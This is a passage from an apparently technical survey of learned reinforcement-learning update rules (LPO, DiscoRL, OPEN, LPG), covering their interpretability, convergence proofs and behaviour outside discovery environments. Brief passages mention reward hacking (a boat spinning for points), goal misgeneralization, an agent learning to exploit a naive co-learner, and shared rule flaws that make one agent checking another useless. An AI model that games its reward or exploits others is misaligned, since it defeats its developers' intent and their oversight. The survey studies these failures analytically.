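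Under DPO, once an action's probability has doubled, an advantage of 3 produces a weaker push than an advantage of 1. LPO's plots show the same pattern. Lu and colleagues suggest that this protects the agent from extreme advantages, which may come from errors in the value estimates. When an action has an advantage of −1, DPO lowers its probability to about 0.56 times the old value and raises it again if it falls further. If the old policy took the action 10% of the time, DPO stops lowering its probability at about 5.6%, while PPO stops at 8%.

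Both features keep the policy from settling on a few actions. On Ant, agents trained with LPO or DPO had more random policies than PPO agents throughout training, without an explicit bonus for randomness. Across eight simulated robot tasks, DPO with settings chosen for PPO matched LPO and beat PPO on most tasks.

That result helps explain why LPO works, because it shows that the two features are enough to reproduce its returns. It does not separate their effects, so either one might account for most of the gain. LPO's plots also have sharp spikes near a ratio of 1. Lu and colleagues left these out of the formula because adding them did not improve performance, and they suspect the spikes are a by-product of the network's design. But they used return to judge whether a feature mattered, and a feature that doesn't change return could still influence which of several equally successful behaviors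 an agent learns.

The plot also depends on where the search started. When Lu and colleagues started the search from random weights and used five robot tasks, the learned rule limited changes only for negative advantages and performed much worse than LPO.

### What DiscoRL's predictions contain

DiscoRL's rule is far too large for a heat map, so Oh and colleagues examined the predictions it trains agents to make. They found that these predictions identify events a moderate time ahead, including large rewards and the future entropy of the agent's policy. Entropy measures how undecided the agent is. It is 0.69 for an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability, and 0.06 for one that picks the same action 99% of the time.

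A value function does not contain this information. A guaranteed reward of 10 and a 10% chance of 100 have the same expected return, but only the second can bring a large reward. Future entropy is even less related to the value function, since it describes the agent's behavior, not its reward.

The finding doesn't show how the rule uses these predictions. The rule might reinforce actions that lead to situations where the agent will be undecided, which would encourage exploration, or it might discourage them, which would keep the agent in situations where it already favors one action. These two uses would produce very different agents. The finding also doesn't show what most of the predictions represent, since large rewards and future entropy are only two examples of what they capture.

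An experiment by Luo and Li shows that a prediction's content is an unreliable guide to its role in training. They trained agents with Disco103 alongside partners that were also learning. They report that one of the agents' learned predictions stayed almost uniform, and so contained hardly any information. Yet when they removed the part of the loss that trains this prediction, the agents' policies became less random (entropy fell by 0.23) and their gradients grew. Luo and Li conclude that the prediction was stabilizing training. This may be because training the prediction also changes network layers that the policy uses.

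### Turning networks into formulas and code

Lu and colleagues worked out their formula by looking at plots. In their 2025 comparison of ways to learn a rule, Goldie and colleagues tested whether a computer could do this step. They tried to turn each black-box rule into a smaller or more readable one.

Goldie and colleagues tried distillation, which trains a second network, the student, to give the same outputs as the first. The student was either the same size or had layers half as wide. They also tried symbolic distillation, in which an evolutionary search looks for a formula that matches the network's outputs. Both methods used artificial inputs, so matching the outputs needed no simulated environments, but the researchers still trained agents to compare versions and pick the best. Separately, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write rules as code. It started from a standard algorithm and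 proposed a new rule after receiving the score of each attempt.

Goldie and colleagues applied these methods to LPO, LPG and three learned optimizers. The simplest optimizer had only OPEN's eight standard inputs, including the six running averages of past gradients. The other two were versions of OPEN, one with memory and one without. They learned LPO and the two memoryless optimizers twice, once on Ant and once on MinAtar, a set of four small Atari-like games. They took OPEN with memory from earlier work on MinAtar, and learned LPG on grid worlds. They tested LPG only on MinAtar, and the other rules on MinAtar, four simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and Craftax-Classic.

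| Rule | Distilled network | Distilled formula | Language model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | about as good as the original, often slightly better in new environments | about as good as the original | worse in the discovery environments, best in new ones |
| Eight-input optimizer | no cure for the original's failure on Ant | poor; training broke down in new environments after discovery on MinAtar | clearly best in both |
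| OPEN without memory | same size slightly better in new environments after discovery on MinAtar; smaller sometimes worse | failed | failed |
| OPEN with memory | poor | not tried | better than the original in new environments |
| LPG | better on average in new environments, with wide uncertainty | not tried | not tried |

Goldie and colleagues did not try to find formulas for rules with memory because there would be too many variables. A formula cannot carry memory between steps, so it would need the inputs from a window of recent steps. With 19 inputs and a window of 20 steps, that makes 380 variables. A formula that used each variable once and combined them two at a time would have 759 parts. The largest formula their search allowed had 60 parts, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with size.

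Even 20 inputs without memory were too many. Goldie and colleagues describe the resulting formulas for OPEN as simple and almost constant. The formula from Ant uses only two of its 20 inputs, random noise and the size of one running average. Here, reading the formula does explain why the rule failed, because without the direction of a gradient it cannot determine which change would reduce the loss.

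Goldie and colleagues ran each discovery process only once because of the compute required, so luck may account for some of the differences between methods. The language model's optimizers also had an advantage in the comparison because they used a learning rate tuned for the starting algorithm in each environment, including the new ones.

### Does readability cost performance?

Replacing LPO's network with a formula apparently doesn't reduce performance. The hand-made formula performed as well as the network, and so did the automatically generated ones. LPO has only two underlying inputs and no memory, and its search began near a formula people already understood.

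The results for optimizers are harder to interpret. The language model's version of OPEN with memory did well in new environments, but it was readable because it stayed very close to Adam, the algorithm it had started from. It used OPEN's extra information for little besides varying the update between layers, and later attempts to use more of that information made performance much worse. The original network performed better in the discovery environments, and Goldie and colleagues think it had overfitted to them.

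So making a rule readable seems to sacrifice more performance when the rule relies more on combining many inputs or remembering them. OPEN has around a thousand weights and was already too complicated to turn into a good formula. DiscoRL's rule has more than 700 times as many weights and a long memory. Developers who want a rule that people can read may therefore have to restrict its inputs before the search begins, as Lu and colleagues did, and risk missing better rules.

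### Readable code can still mislead

Goldie and colleagues rated interpretability by their own judgment, as low, medium or high. They also published the formulas and code, so anyone can check how much a reader learns from them. The formula for the eight-input optimizer learned on MinAtar simplifies to

$$u = \text{ReLU}\big(\tanh\big(0.00037\,(4.07 + 0.54\,g + m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4)\big)\big),$$

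where $u$ is the update for one parameter, $g$ is its gradient and the $m_i$ are four of the running averages. With small gradients, $u$ is about 0.0015 whatever the gradient's sign. Every parameter would then move in the same direction, which looks like a broken optimizer. But OPEN's code subtracts the average update from all updates before applying them. If the code around this formula does the same, the constant 4.07 cancels and ordinary gradient descent with momentum is left. A reader who saw only the formula could not tell which of these it was.

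When Goldie and colleagues used this formula in new environments, it produced returns that were not valid numbers, which usually means a calculation has overflowed. The formula cannot overflow on its own, because it contains no division and its output always lies between 0 and 1. The problem must have developed as the formula updated a network many times. One possible cause, which only a training run could confirm, is that $u$ can rise to 1 for very large positive gradients but stops at 0 for very large negative ones.

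The language model's code comes with names and comments, which can give false confidence. For LPO's place in the algorithm it wrote a function called `log_poly_clip`, which computes the penalty

$$\max\!\left(0,\ A\left[\tfrac{x^2}{2} - \log\!\left(1 + \tfrac{x^2}{2}\right)\right]\right), \qquad x = \frac{\log \rho}{\epsilon}.$$

The part in square brackets is never negative. For a good action, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the penalty stops the probability from rising beyond about 1.19 times its old value, close to PPO's limit of 1.2. For a bad action, $A$ is negative, so the product is never above zero. The penalty is therefore always zero, and the function doesn't limit how far an update can lower the action's probability. PPO has such a limit, and LPO even pushes the probability back up.

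The comment beside this line correctly says that the calculation multiplies by the advantage and prevents negative results, but it doesn't mention the consequence. Goldie and colleagues attribute the good performance of the language model's rules in new environments to their similarity to PPO, but this rule lacks half of PPO's limit. Leaving out that half may do little harm to returns, but anyone who trusted the function's name would think it was there.

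Another example is the code that the language model wrote for OPEN without memory on Ant. Its second-to-last step divides the update by the neuron's dormancy score plus 0.0000001, which the comments call normalization. A typical neuron scores 1, so its update barely changes. A completely silent neuron scores 0, so its update is multiplied by ten million. The code also adds a little random noise for exploration, and with Ant's learning rate of 0.17, early noise could change a silent neuron's weight by about 17,000 in one update. This might explain why the rule failed, but only if some neurons were nearly or completely silent. Each line is easy to follow, but a reader has to work out what happens at a score of zero to notice the problem.

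### One rule that trains different agents

A patient reader can work out the function in these examples, but recent work on games with two learning players shows how much about the agents would still be unknown. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule learned for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. After each match of 20 rounds, the rule adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating in five situations: at the start of a match and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. It uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in the matches, without access to the opponent's policy.

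Lee and colleagues first paired the agent with a naive learner, which improves its own policy after each match as if the agent's policy were fixed. Both players began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated 93% of the time and the agent only 16%, so the agent was exploiting it. When two agents trained by the same frozen rule played each other, they cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds, so whether the rule led to exploitation or cooperation depended on who else was learning.

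Lee and colleagues also tested whether the agent's final policy alone explained the exploitation. When they gave the agent that policy from the first match and switched off its updates, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. The learner's earlier cooperation had come from how the agent's policy changed during training, so someone who inspected only the finished agent would have missed how the exploitation happened.

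The discovery conditions explain the pattern more easily than the rule's weights do. At first, 40% of training lifetimes were against copies, and the meta-objective credited each player with the average of the two players' returns, which rewards mutual cooperation. Another 40% were against naive learners, and in those only the agent's own return counted. A developer who knew this could have predicted both behaviors without looking inside the network.

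Lee and colleagues used a much more restricted rule for a second, more complicated game, in which players collect coins in a grid world. The rule can only multiply the ordinary policy gradient by a number between −1 and 1, chosen according to which coin each player last picked up. The learned multipliers were always close to 1, so the rule was practically the same as REINFORCE. Lee and colleagues could tell this from the multipliers alone because the rule could change nothing else. This restriction probably also kept the rule from learning to influence its opponents, and it came third of five methods.

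## What can be proved about a learned rule

Lee and colleagues knew what their second rule could do because they had limited it to scaling the ordinary policy gradient. Limits like this also make proofs possible. Researchers can restrict the search to a family of rules that a theorem already covers, or let it return any rule and use a separate, proven method to catch bad updates. Both approaches have produced correct theorems, but most of these concern rising return or falling loss under conditions that deep reinforcement learning doesn't meet, and don't show whether the trained agent does what its developers want.

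### Searching only among proven rules

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, proved a result that covers a whole family of policy updates at once. In its simplest form, each member of the family chooses its new policy by

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{N}(\pi_{\text{old}})} \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big] - \mathcal{D}_{\text{old}}(\pi \mid s)\Big].$$

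The first term is the average advantage of the actions the new policy would take, judged by the old policy's values. The second, $\mathcal{D}$, is the drift function, a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of policies the update may choose from, which can include all of them. The drift function has to meet three conditions:

1. It is never negative.
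2. It is zero when the new policy equals the old one.
3. Its gradient is also zero there.

Every update of this form raises the expected return by at least the average penalty it pays,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\mathcal{D}_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \mid s_0)\big],$$

where $s_0$ is a state in which an episode starts. With enough updates, the return converges to the highest one possible.

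The first half of the proof starts from the old policy, which scores zero because its average advantage over itself and its penalty are both zero. The best available policy must therefore score at least zero, so its average advantage is at least as large as its penalty, which is never negative. A policy whose actions have a nonnegative average advantage in every state can't do worse than the old one.

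The third condition keeps the agent from getting stuck when a better policy is nearby. Suppose that moving the policy a distance $x$ toward a better action gains $0.1x$. A penalty of $x^2$ leaves a net gain for any move shorter than 0.1, but a penalty of $x$ makes every move a net loss, so the agent would never change its policy.

### Checking PPO

PPO belongs to this family. Its clipped objective equals the policy ratio $\rho$ times the advantage, minus the penalty

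$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\big[\rho - \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\big] A\Big),$$

averaged over the old policy's actions. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ it gives these values:

| Policy ratio | Advantage | Clipped ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3 | −2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The product in the first row is $(1.3 - 1.2) \times 2 = 0.2$. ReLU turns negative products, such as the −0.2 in the fourth row, into zero, so the penalty is never negative. Clipping doesn't change ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, so the penalty is flat at zero around a ratio of 1, which satisfies the other two conditions.

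People had usually justified PPO as an approximation to trust-region methods, which keep each new policy within a set distance of the old one, but later studies found that PPO doesn't respect such a distance. Kuba and colleagues gave PPO a separate justification. They also offer an explanation for why a version that looked closer to trust-region theory failed in practice. In that version, PPO's developers used a penalty whose weight they scaled up or down, typically by 1.5, whenever an update missed a target size. The jumps in the weight make the penalty discontinuous, so it isn't a valid drift function. Other researchers later got strong results with a fixed weight.

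This fits the theorem, but so does having no penalty at all, because a drift function that is zero everywhere meets all three conditions. The best update is then to switch straight to the action with the highest advantage in every state, which works very well when the advantages are exact. Real agents need a penalty because their advantage estimates are partly wrong. Since the theorem assumes exact advantages, it can't explain why one penalty trains better agents than another.

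### A network that meets the conditions with any weights

Lu and colleagues designed the network in Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) so that the search could never leave the family. The network's raw output $u$ is always zero at a ratio of 1, as described earlier, and the last layer computes $\text{ReLU}(u - 0.000001)$. ReLU rules out negative penalties. The subtraction keeps the penalty at exactly zero for ratios so close to 1 that $u$ is below 0.000001, so the gradient there is also zero. These properties hold for any weights, so evolution strategies can change the weights freely.

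A rule can belong to the family and still learn very slowly. Suppose the weights make $u = 5(\rho - 1)$ and a good action has an advantage of 1. Raising the ratio $\rho$ helps only up to 1.0000002, because beyond that the penalty grows five times as fast as the gain. The agent would therefore need about 3.5 million updates to double the action's probability. The theorem covers this network as fully as it covers PPO, although an outer loop would discard the network for its low returns.

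Without such an architecture, researchers can steer a search toward the conditions but cannot guarantee that the result meets them. Goldie and colleagues listed all three conditions in the language model's prompt and steered their search for formulas toward functions of $\log\rho$ and $\rho - 1$. The formula they found for the LPO network learned on Ant meets the conditions, but the one for the network learned on MinAtar does not. At a ratio of 0.9 and an advantage of 1, the MinAtar formula gives a penalty of −0.055, and at a ratio of 1 its slope is 0.57 instead of 0. Agents still did about as well with this formula as with the network, probably because a slope of 0.57 cancels only part of the normal push toward a good action.

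The language model's `log_poly_clip` is the reverse case, a valid drift function that puts no limit on how far a bad action's probability can fall. A rule can produce good returns without meeting the conditions, and meeting them does not guarantee the protection that people associate with PPO.

### Falling back on a proven method

The other approach accepts any learned rule and checks its updates one at a time. So far, researchers have developed it mainly for learned optimizers outside reinforcement learning. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, paired a learned optimizer with a fallback such as gradient descent with a safe step size. The learned optimizer proposes a point $y$, and the guard accepts it if

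$$\|y - T(y)\| \le \alpha\mu.$$

$T(y)$ is the point the fallback would move to from $y$, so the left side is zero only at a solution. The factor $\alpha$ is below 1, and $\mu$ is a reference value based on earlier distances. If the proposal fails, the optimizer takes the fallback's step from its current point.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\mu$ starts at 1, then is updated to the distance at the most recent success. The guard accepts a proposal with a distance of 0.8, so the next one must have a distance of at most 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). If the guard accepts proposals infinitely often, the distance shrinks to zero. Otherwise, the fallback eventually runs alone, and the fallback's own convergence theorem applies. Other choices of $\mu$, such as a running average, tolerate a few bad steps, which is useful because some good learned optimizers get worse before they get better. In one test on problems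 unlike those used in training, the guard intervened only at steps 2, 7 and 12.

The theorem applies to convex problems, where every local minimum is global. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) presents a simpler guard intended for neural networks. The learned optimizer and gradient descent each take a step from the same point, and the guard keeps whichever result has the lower loss, so each step lowers the loss at least as much as gradient descent would from that point. The paper proves that this method reaches the minimum when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, but claims only that it reaches a local minimum for other losses.

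The proof assumes that the guard compares exact losses, but computing the exact loss of a neural network at every step takes too long. In the experiments, each optimizer instead took ten steps, and the guard compared the results on ten fresh batches of data. On the dataset it had learned from, the learned optimizer was fastest for about 1,000 steps and then diverged, and the guard correctly switched to gradient descent. On a different dataset, the guarded optimizer began to diverge after 20,000 steps. Vítků and colleagues suspect that the loss was so low by then that noise between batches exceeded the difference between the two candidates, so the guard kept choosing the wrong one.

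Newer designs also leave the final decision to fixed tests. In *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (2026), neural networks make proposals only when the classical method stalls or one of its procedures fails. The optimizer ignores a proposal if the network's inputs look unfamiliar or if the proposal fails a fixed check. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) describes a controller that undoes updates when separate measurements show that training has become unstable. Its theorems limit how much damage a bad update can do but don't guarantee convergence. This goal is more modest and perhaps more realistic for deep networks. Some guards have no proof, such as the one released with *VeLO* (2022), a learned optimizer, which combines gradients from several batches into one step if a run would otherwise exceed 150,000 steps.

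Guarding a reinforcement learning rule would be harder, because comparing two candidate agents requires running both, and returns are noisy. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 100 and the candidates' mean returns differ by 5, each check would require about 3,200 episodes per candidate for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A guard that compared only immediate results would also reintroduce short-horizon bias and reject the bold schedule described earlier.

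### Learned steps that have to fade

No check is needed if the form of the rule already ensures convergence. Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, add a learned term to gradient descent on a loss $f$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\nabla f(x_t) + v_t, \qquad \sum_t |v_t|^2 < \infty.$$

If the loss is smooth and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, the gradient goes to zero for any learned terms $v_t$ whose squares have a finite sum. The sum is finite for terms of size $1/t$ (about 1.64), but infinite for terms that stay at 0.01 forever. A learned rule can guarantee a finite sum by using one network, which is stable by design, to set the size of $v_t$ and a second, unrestricted network to set its direction.

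Martin and Furieri also proved the converse: every algorithm that converges fast enough for its updates and gradients to have finite sums of squares can be written in this form. The restriction therefore excludes none of these algorithms, but it excludes little else either. The learned term can do anything for the first million updates and then drop to zero, and the sum of squares is still finite. Any real training run ends after finitely many updates, so no run could contradict the theorem. The theorem also guarantees only convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, which can be a poor local minimum. Martin and Furieri say that their approach shifts the difficulty to choosing a performance measure that reflects what the designer wants, which is the specification problem.

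A stronger result establishes how fast the algorithm converges. *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees* (Martin, Manchester and Furieri, 2025) starts from a baseline whose distance to a solution shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and adds a learned term that shrinks at the same rate. Suppose the factor is 0.9 and the initial distance is 1. If the learned terms have sizes 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and all point away from the solution, the distance after $t$ steps is $(t+1) \times 0.9^t$. After 10 steps that is 3.8, compared with 0.35 for the baseline alone, but after 100 steps it is below 0.003. The theorem covers several kinds of well-behaved problem, including some that aren't convex. The experiments involved solving linear equations and controlling a simple dynamical system.

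*Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that learning the step sizes can speed up gradient descent, but the proof relies on very wide network layers and a special initialization.

### Where deep reinforcement learning breaks the assumptions

| Proof | What it assumes | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror learning | exact advantages | a network estimates them from samples |
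| Mirror learning | the best allowed policy at every update | a few gradient steps approximate it |
| Mirror learning | free choice of policy in each state, and training that covers every state | states share weights, and an agent never visits most of them |
| Heaton and colleagues' guard | a convex problem | losses of deep networks are not convex |
| Vítků and colleagues' guard | exact losses | the guard compares noisy estimates |
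| Fading learned term | a fixed, smooth loss and unlimited time | the data change with the policy, and training stops |

The first assumption fails by more than one might expect. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far errors in the value function can distort PPO's usual advantage estimates. At Goldie and colleagues' settings, the bound is 1.83 times the largest value error. If values can be off by 0.5, advantages can be off by up to 0.92, so an action with a true advantage of +0.5 can get a negative estimate.

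GRPO can also misjudge individual steps, because the group average it subtracts from an answer's reward estimates the value at the start of the answer, not at the current point. Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time, has reached a point from which it would succeed 80% of the time, and takes a step that lowers this to 60%. The step's true advantage is −0.2, but GRPO's estimate, before dividing by the standard deviation, averages 0.6 − 0.25 = +0.35.

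In a plain policy gradient, the extra 0.55 is the same for every possible next step and cancels out. Clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so the 0.55 no longer cancels in PPO's update, and Hu and colleagues show that PPO loses the guarantee of steady improvement. The GRPO variants that Xia and colleagues found by search therefore started from a rule without that guarantee. SeeUPO restores it for multi-turn conversations by updating the last turn first, so that each earlier turn adapts to later ones that have already improved. One 14-billion-parameter model also scored 43 to 55% higher when trained with SeeUPO than with existing rules.

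Theorists can relax the assumptions. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) allows for approximation errors, but its proof then guarantees progress only down to an error floor. The paper leaves open whether its assumption about those errors is necessary.

### A proof about return is only about return

Even if every assumption held, mirror learning would take the reward as given. One of the games Kuba and colleagues used to test their theorem has five states in a row. Leaving at the right end gives a reward of 10 and leaving at the left end gives −10, while every other step gives 0.1 if it goes left and −0.1 if it goes right. Any valid rule learns to go right, but if every sign were reversed, the theorem would guarantee that the agent learns to go left. In CoastRunners, it would guarantee that the agent eventually finds the highest-scoring way to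 steer the boat, even if that is spinning in circles.

The drift function can't correct this, because it affects only how the agent reaches an optimal policy. All valid drift functions lead to policies that are optimal for the same reward. If several policies are equally good, the drift function may influence which one the agent learns, but the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

The theorem does not rule out goal misgeneralization. It guarantees optimal behavior in every state only if training samples every state with nonzero probability. The coin-collecting agent ran to the wrong place when the coin was on the left because its training had never included such levels, so the theorem's assumption does not hold in this case.

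### What would be worth proving

Some theorems concern safety rather than return. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) describes an algorithm that refines previously trained policies on a new task, with a proof that it respects safety constraints while it learns. This guarantee is much closer to what robot developers need. But people still have to write the constraints, and the proof applies to an algorithm the researchers designed, not to an update rule found by search.

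Kuba and colleagues suggest using the drift function to measure risk. Because each update raises the return by at least its penalty, the total penalty over training can't exceed the total possible gain. If agents start at a return of 2, the best possible return is 10, and training samples states in the same proportions as episodes start in them, the total penalty is at most 8. But the penalty compares each policy only with the one just before it, so the bound limits sudden changes but not where the agent ends up. For example, if risk is the squared size of a change, one step of size 1 has a penalty of 1, while a hundred steps of size 0.01 have a total penalty of 0.01 and can end in the same place.

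A more useful property of LPO follows from the third condition. The penalty has zero slope at a ratio of 1, so the first gradient step on each batch of new data is the ordinary policy gradient, whatever the network has learned. If developers correct the reward and the advantages change to match, that step follows the correction. The reward-free loss in Evolved Policy Gradients has no such guarantee. But the guarantee covers only one step in 128 in Goldie and colleagues' robot tasks, where agents make four passes over 32 small batches before collecting new data.

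It might be worth proving that a learned rule makes agents follow a corrected reward within some number of updates, or that it never reinforces an action for its effect on users. DiscoRL has too few constraints for existing methods to prove even that return rises. Its network produces a target policy directly, and nothing forces that target to be better than the current policy. The mirror learning proof relies on a quantity that must improve with each update, but no such quantity is known for DiscoRL because the target also depends on a memory of the agent's whole lifetime and on predictions with no assigned meaning.

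DiscoRL agents already learn action values by a hand-designed method, so a check could use those values to reject any target policy with a negative average advantage and keep the agent's current policy. For example, if two actions have advantages of +1 and −1, a target that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average advantage of 0.4 and would pass, while a target of 40% and 60% has an average of −0.2 and would be rejected. With exact values, return would never fall, although it might never reach the optimum. The check would also reject any target that gives up return now in order to explore, and such exploration may be part of what makes the rule work.

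## How learned rules behave outside their discovery environments

No theorem covers the largest learned rules, so their users must rely on tests of the agents the rules train. Developers can replace a single agent that behaves badly, but a defect in the update rule will affect the replacement and every other agent the rule trains. Suppose a company uses one agent to check another's work, and each has a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw. Both agents will be flawed in 0.01% of cases if the flaws arise independently, but in 1% of cases if the flaw comes from a rule they share, so the second agent then adds no protection.

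Hand-written rules can also have shared flaws. But many people have used PPO since 2017 and have had time to find its flaws, while few have used any learned rule.

A rule's defects can also appear late in an agent's lifetime. Unlike a finished agent's policy, which stays fixed between tests, a rule keeps changing the agent, and each update builds on the earlier ones. The loss in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, for example, failed when hoppers trained for much longer than in discovery, and shorter test runs would not have revealed the failure.

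### Finding environments where a rule does badly

Discovering a rule in environments that expose its weaknesses can make it more reliable. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried this with LPG. They discovered rules in grid worlds with varying sizes, walls, episode lengths and objects to collect, then tested each rule on MinAtar. Rules discovered on a larger number of random levels did better. But rules discovered on five levels that people had designed to involve chance and delayed rewards did better than those from 64 random levels, and on one of MinAtar's four games they also did better than those from 1,024.

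To find useful levels automatically, the researchers needed a way to score them. Picking the levels with the lowest returns would favor levels that nobody can solve. They instead trained a second agent on each level with A2C and calculated

$$\text{regret} = \text{return of the A2C agent} - \text{return of the learned rule's agent}.$$

If the A2C agent earns 0.9 and the learned rule's agent earns 0.3, the regret is 0.6. On an impossible level both earn 0, so the regret is 0 and the level gets no priority. The system, GROOVE, stores 4,000 high-regret levels and uses them for about half of all new lifetimes. It measures regret again at the end of each lifetime, so the stored levels change as the rule improves.

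Jackson and colleagues compared GROOVE with ordinary LPG. On new grid worlds, the two performed about equally well on each rule's best-scoring half of the tasks, but GROOVE did better on the rest. LPG fell short of 75% of A2C's return on almost three times as many tasks as GROOVE did. On Atari, which was not used to discover either rule, GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 games and LPG on 17, with one tie. Both were worse than the best hand-designed algorithms. On four ProcGen games, which the researchers chose because A2C could learn them, GROOVE did better on two and LPG on one.

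Measuring regret against a perfect player worked worse than measuring it against A2C. A perfect player needs no training time, so this comparison probably favors levels that are too hard for any learner. With A2C, the search misses levels where both A2C and the learned rule fail, because the regret is close to zero. The regret is also low if the learned rule's agent earns a high return in a way its developers would object to. The same search could look for unwanted behavior, but only with an automatic way to score it.

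### Separating an agent's progress from its partner's

In DiscoRL's held-out benchmarks, only the agent learns. Luo and Li trained Disco103's agents with teammates that were also learning, and compared the rule with OPEN and with MAPPO, a hand-written version of PPO for teams. They did more than 1,800 training and evaluation runs on simulated robots and Overcooked, a two-player cooking game.

When two learners improve together, their shared score doesn't show who improved. Luo and Li therefore saved both players before and after training and tested all four combinations:

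| | Untrained partner | Trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | $J_{00}$ | $J_{01}$ |
| Trained agent | $J_{10}$ | $J_{11}$ |

Each $J$ is the team's average return. The team's total gain splits into three parts:

$$J_{11} - J_{00} = (J_{10} - J_{00}) + (J_{01} - J_{00}) + (J_{11} - J_{10} - J_{01} + J_{00}).$$

These are the gain from training only the agent, the gain from training only the partner, and any gain from training the two together.

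In a navigation task where each robot had to reach its own goal, the Disco103 team's return rose by 1.066 over about 131,000 steps. But when the trained agent was paired again with its untrained partner, the return was 0.119 lower than before training. The partner's learning and the pair's adaptation to each other must therefore account for 1.185, which is more than the whole gain.

A low score with an untrained partner could just mean that the agent relied on a competent one, so Luo and Li also tested each agent with ten unfamiliar partners. Disco103's agents changed by −0.036, indistinguishable from no change, whereas MAPPO's improved by about 1.0. A developer who looked only at the rising team return would have missed that Disco103's agents had learned nothing they could use with other partners.

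### Higher return, fewer completed tasks

The ranking reversed when training continued to about 1.05 million steps. Disco103's gain with unfamiliar partners rose to 1.38, compared with 1.25 for MAPPO. It also slightly overtook MAPPO in team return, at 1.83 against 1.74, though one of the two statistical tests left some doubt about that difference. The short test had therefore shown only that Disco103 was slow to learn this task.

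Return was still misleading after the longer run. A team completes the task only if both robots are at their goals at the same time. With unfamiliar partners, Disco103's agents did this in 46% of episodes and MAPPO's in 95%. Luo and Li suggest that Disco103's teammates settled on compromises that brought them closer to their goals without both arriving. An outer loop that scored only return would have ranked Disco103 above MAPPO despite its lower completion rate.

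In some runs, the partner learned in a separate copy of the environment, so it couldn't adapt to the agent's habits. This raised Disco103's completion rate with unfamiliar partners from 46% to 56%. After 131,000 steps, the same change raised OPEN's rate from 72% to 83%. At that point, OPEN's return with unfamiliar partners was about the same as MAPPO's and much higher than Disco103's. OPEN keeps PPO's loss, and the researchers ran it inside the same code as MAPPO, so it may have transferred well because less of it was new.

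### Staying out of the way in Overcooked

In the Overcooked test, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soup. MAPPO did much better with the partner it had trained with, and Disco103 did better with unfamiliar ones. The table gives the scores along with some figures derived from the published averages:

| | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score with own partner | 2.81 | 18.49 |
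| Score with ten unfamiliar partners, before training | 13.34 | 12.80 |
| Score with ten unfamiliar partners, after training | 9.96 | 2.99 |
| With the two scripted partners, after training | 47.24 | 11.48 |
| With the other eight partners, after training | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Episodes with a soup delivered, unfamiliar partners | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| Time spent colliding or blocked, unfamiliar partners | 12.8% | 28.1% |

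Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO's agents learned rigid conventions, such as who walks where, that failed with partners they hadn't trained with. The collision figures support this. But training lowered both methods' scores with unfamiliar partners, so Disco103 did better because its scores fell less.

About 95% of Disco103's score of 9.96 comes from the two scripted partners, which can complete the whole recipe alone, so an agent does well with them largely by staying out of their way. With the other eight partners, MAPPO scored slightly higher, and the two methods delivered soup in almost the same share of episodes. Disco103 had also learned much less, as its score of 2.81 with its own partner shows, so it may have had fewer habits that could interfere. The result is only weak evidence that Disco103 teaches agents to cooperate, though it is good evidence that a high team score can hide brittle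 teamwork.

### How general are the findings?

In another task, two robots fly in formation and the leader shields the other from the wind. Luo and Li varied the shielding strength from zero to 1.5 times its normal level. When partners learned from shared experience, Disco103's average return over the run stayed close to 0.3 at every strength. When partners learned in a separate copy, its average return fell from −0.17 without shielding to −0.49 with the strongest shielding. MAPPO averaged roughly 0.5 in both setups.

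The paper calls this a scaling law, one of five laws it presents. The trend is clear in the data, but it comes from six settings of one two-robot task, in runs of about 131,000 steps. In a smaller set of runs lasting 1.05 million steps at normal shielding, Disco103 ended at 1.21 with shared experience and 1.23 with separate experience, so the separate partner may have slowed learning without limiting what the agents could eventually learn. It is safer to treat all five laws as findings about these tasks, partners and training lengths.

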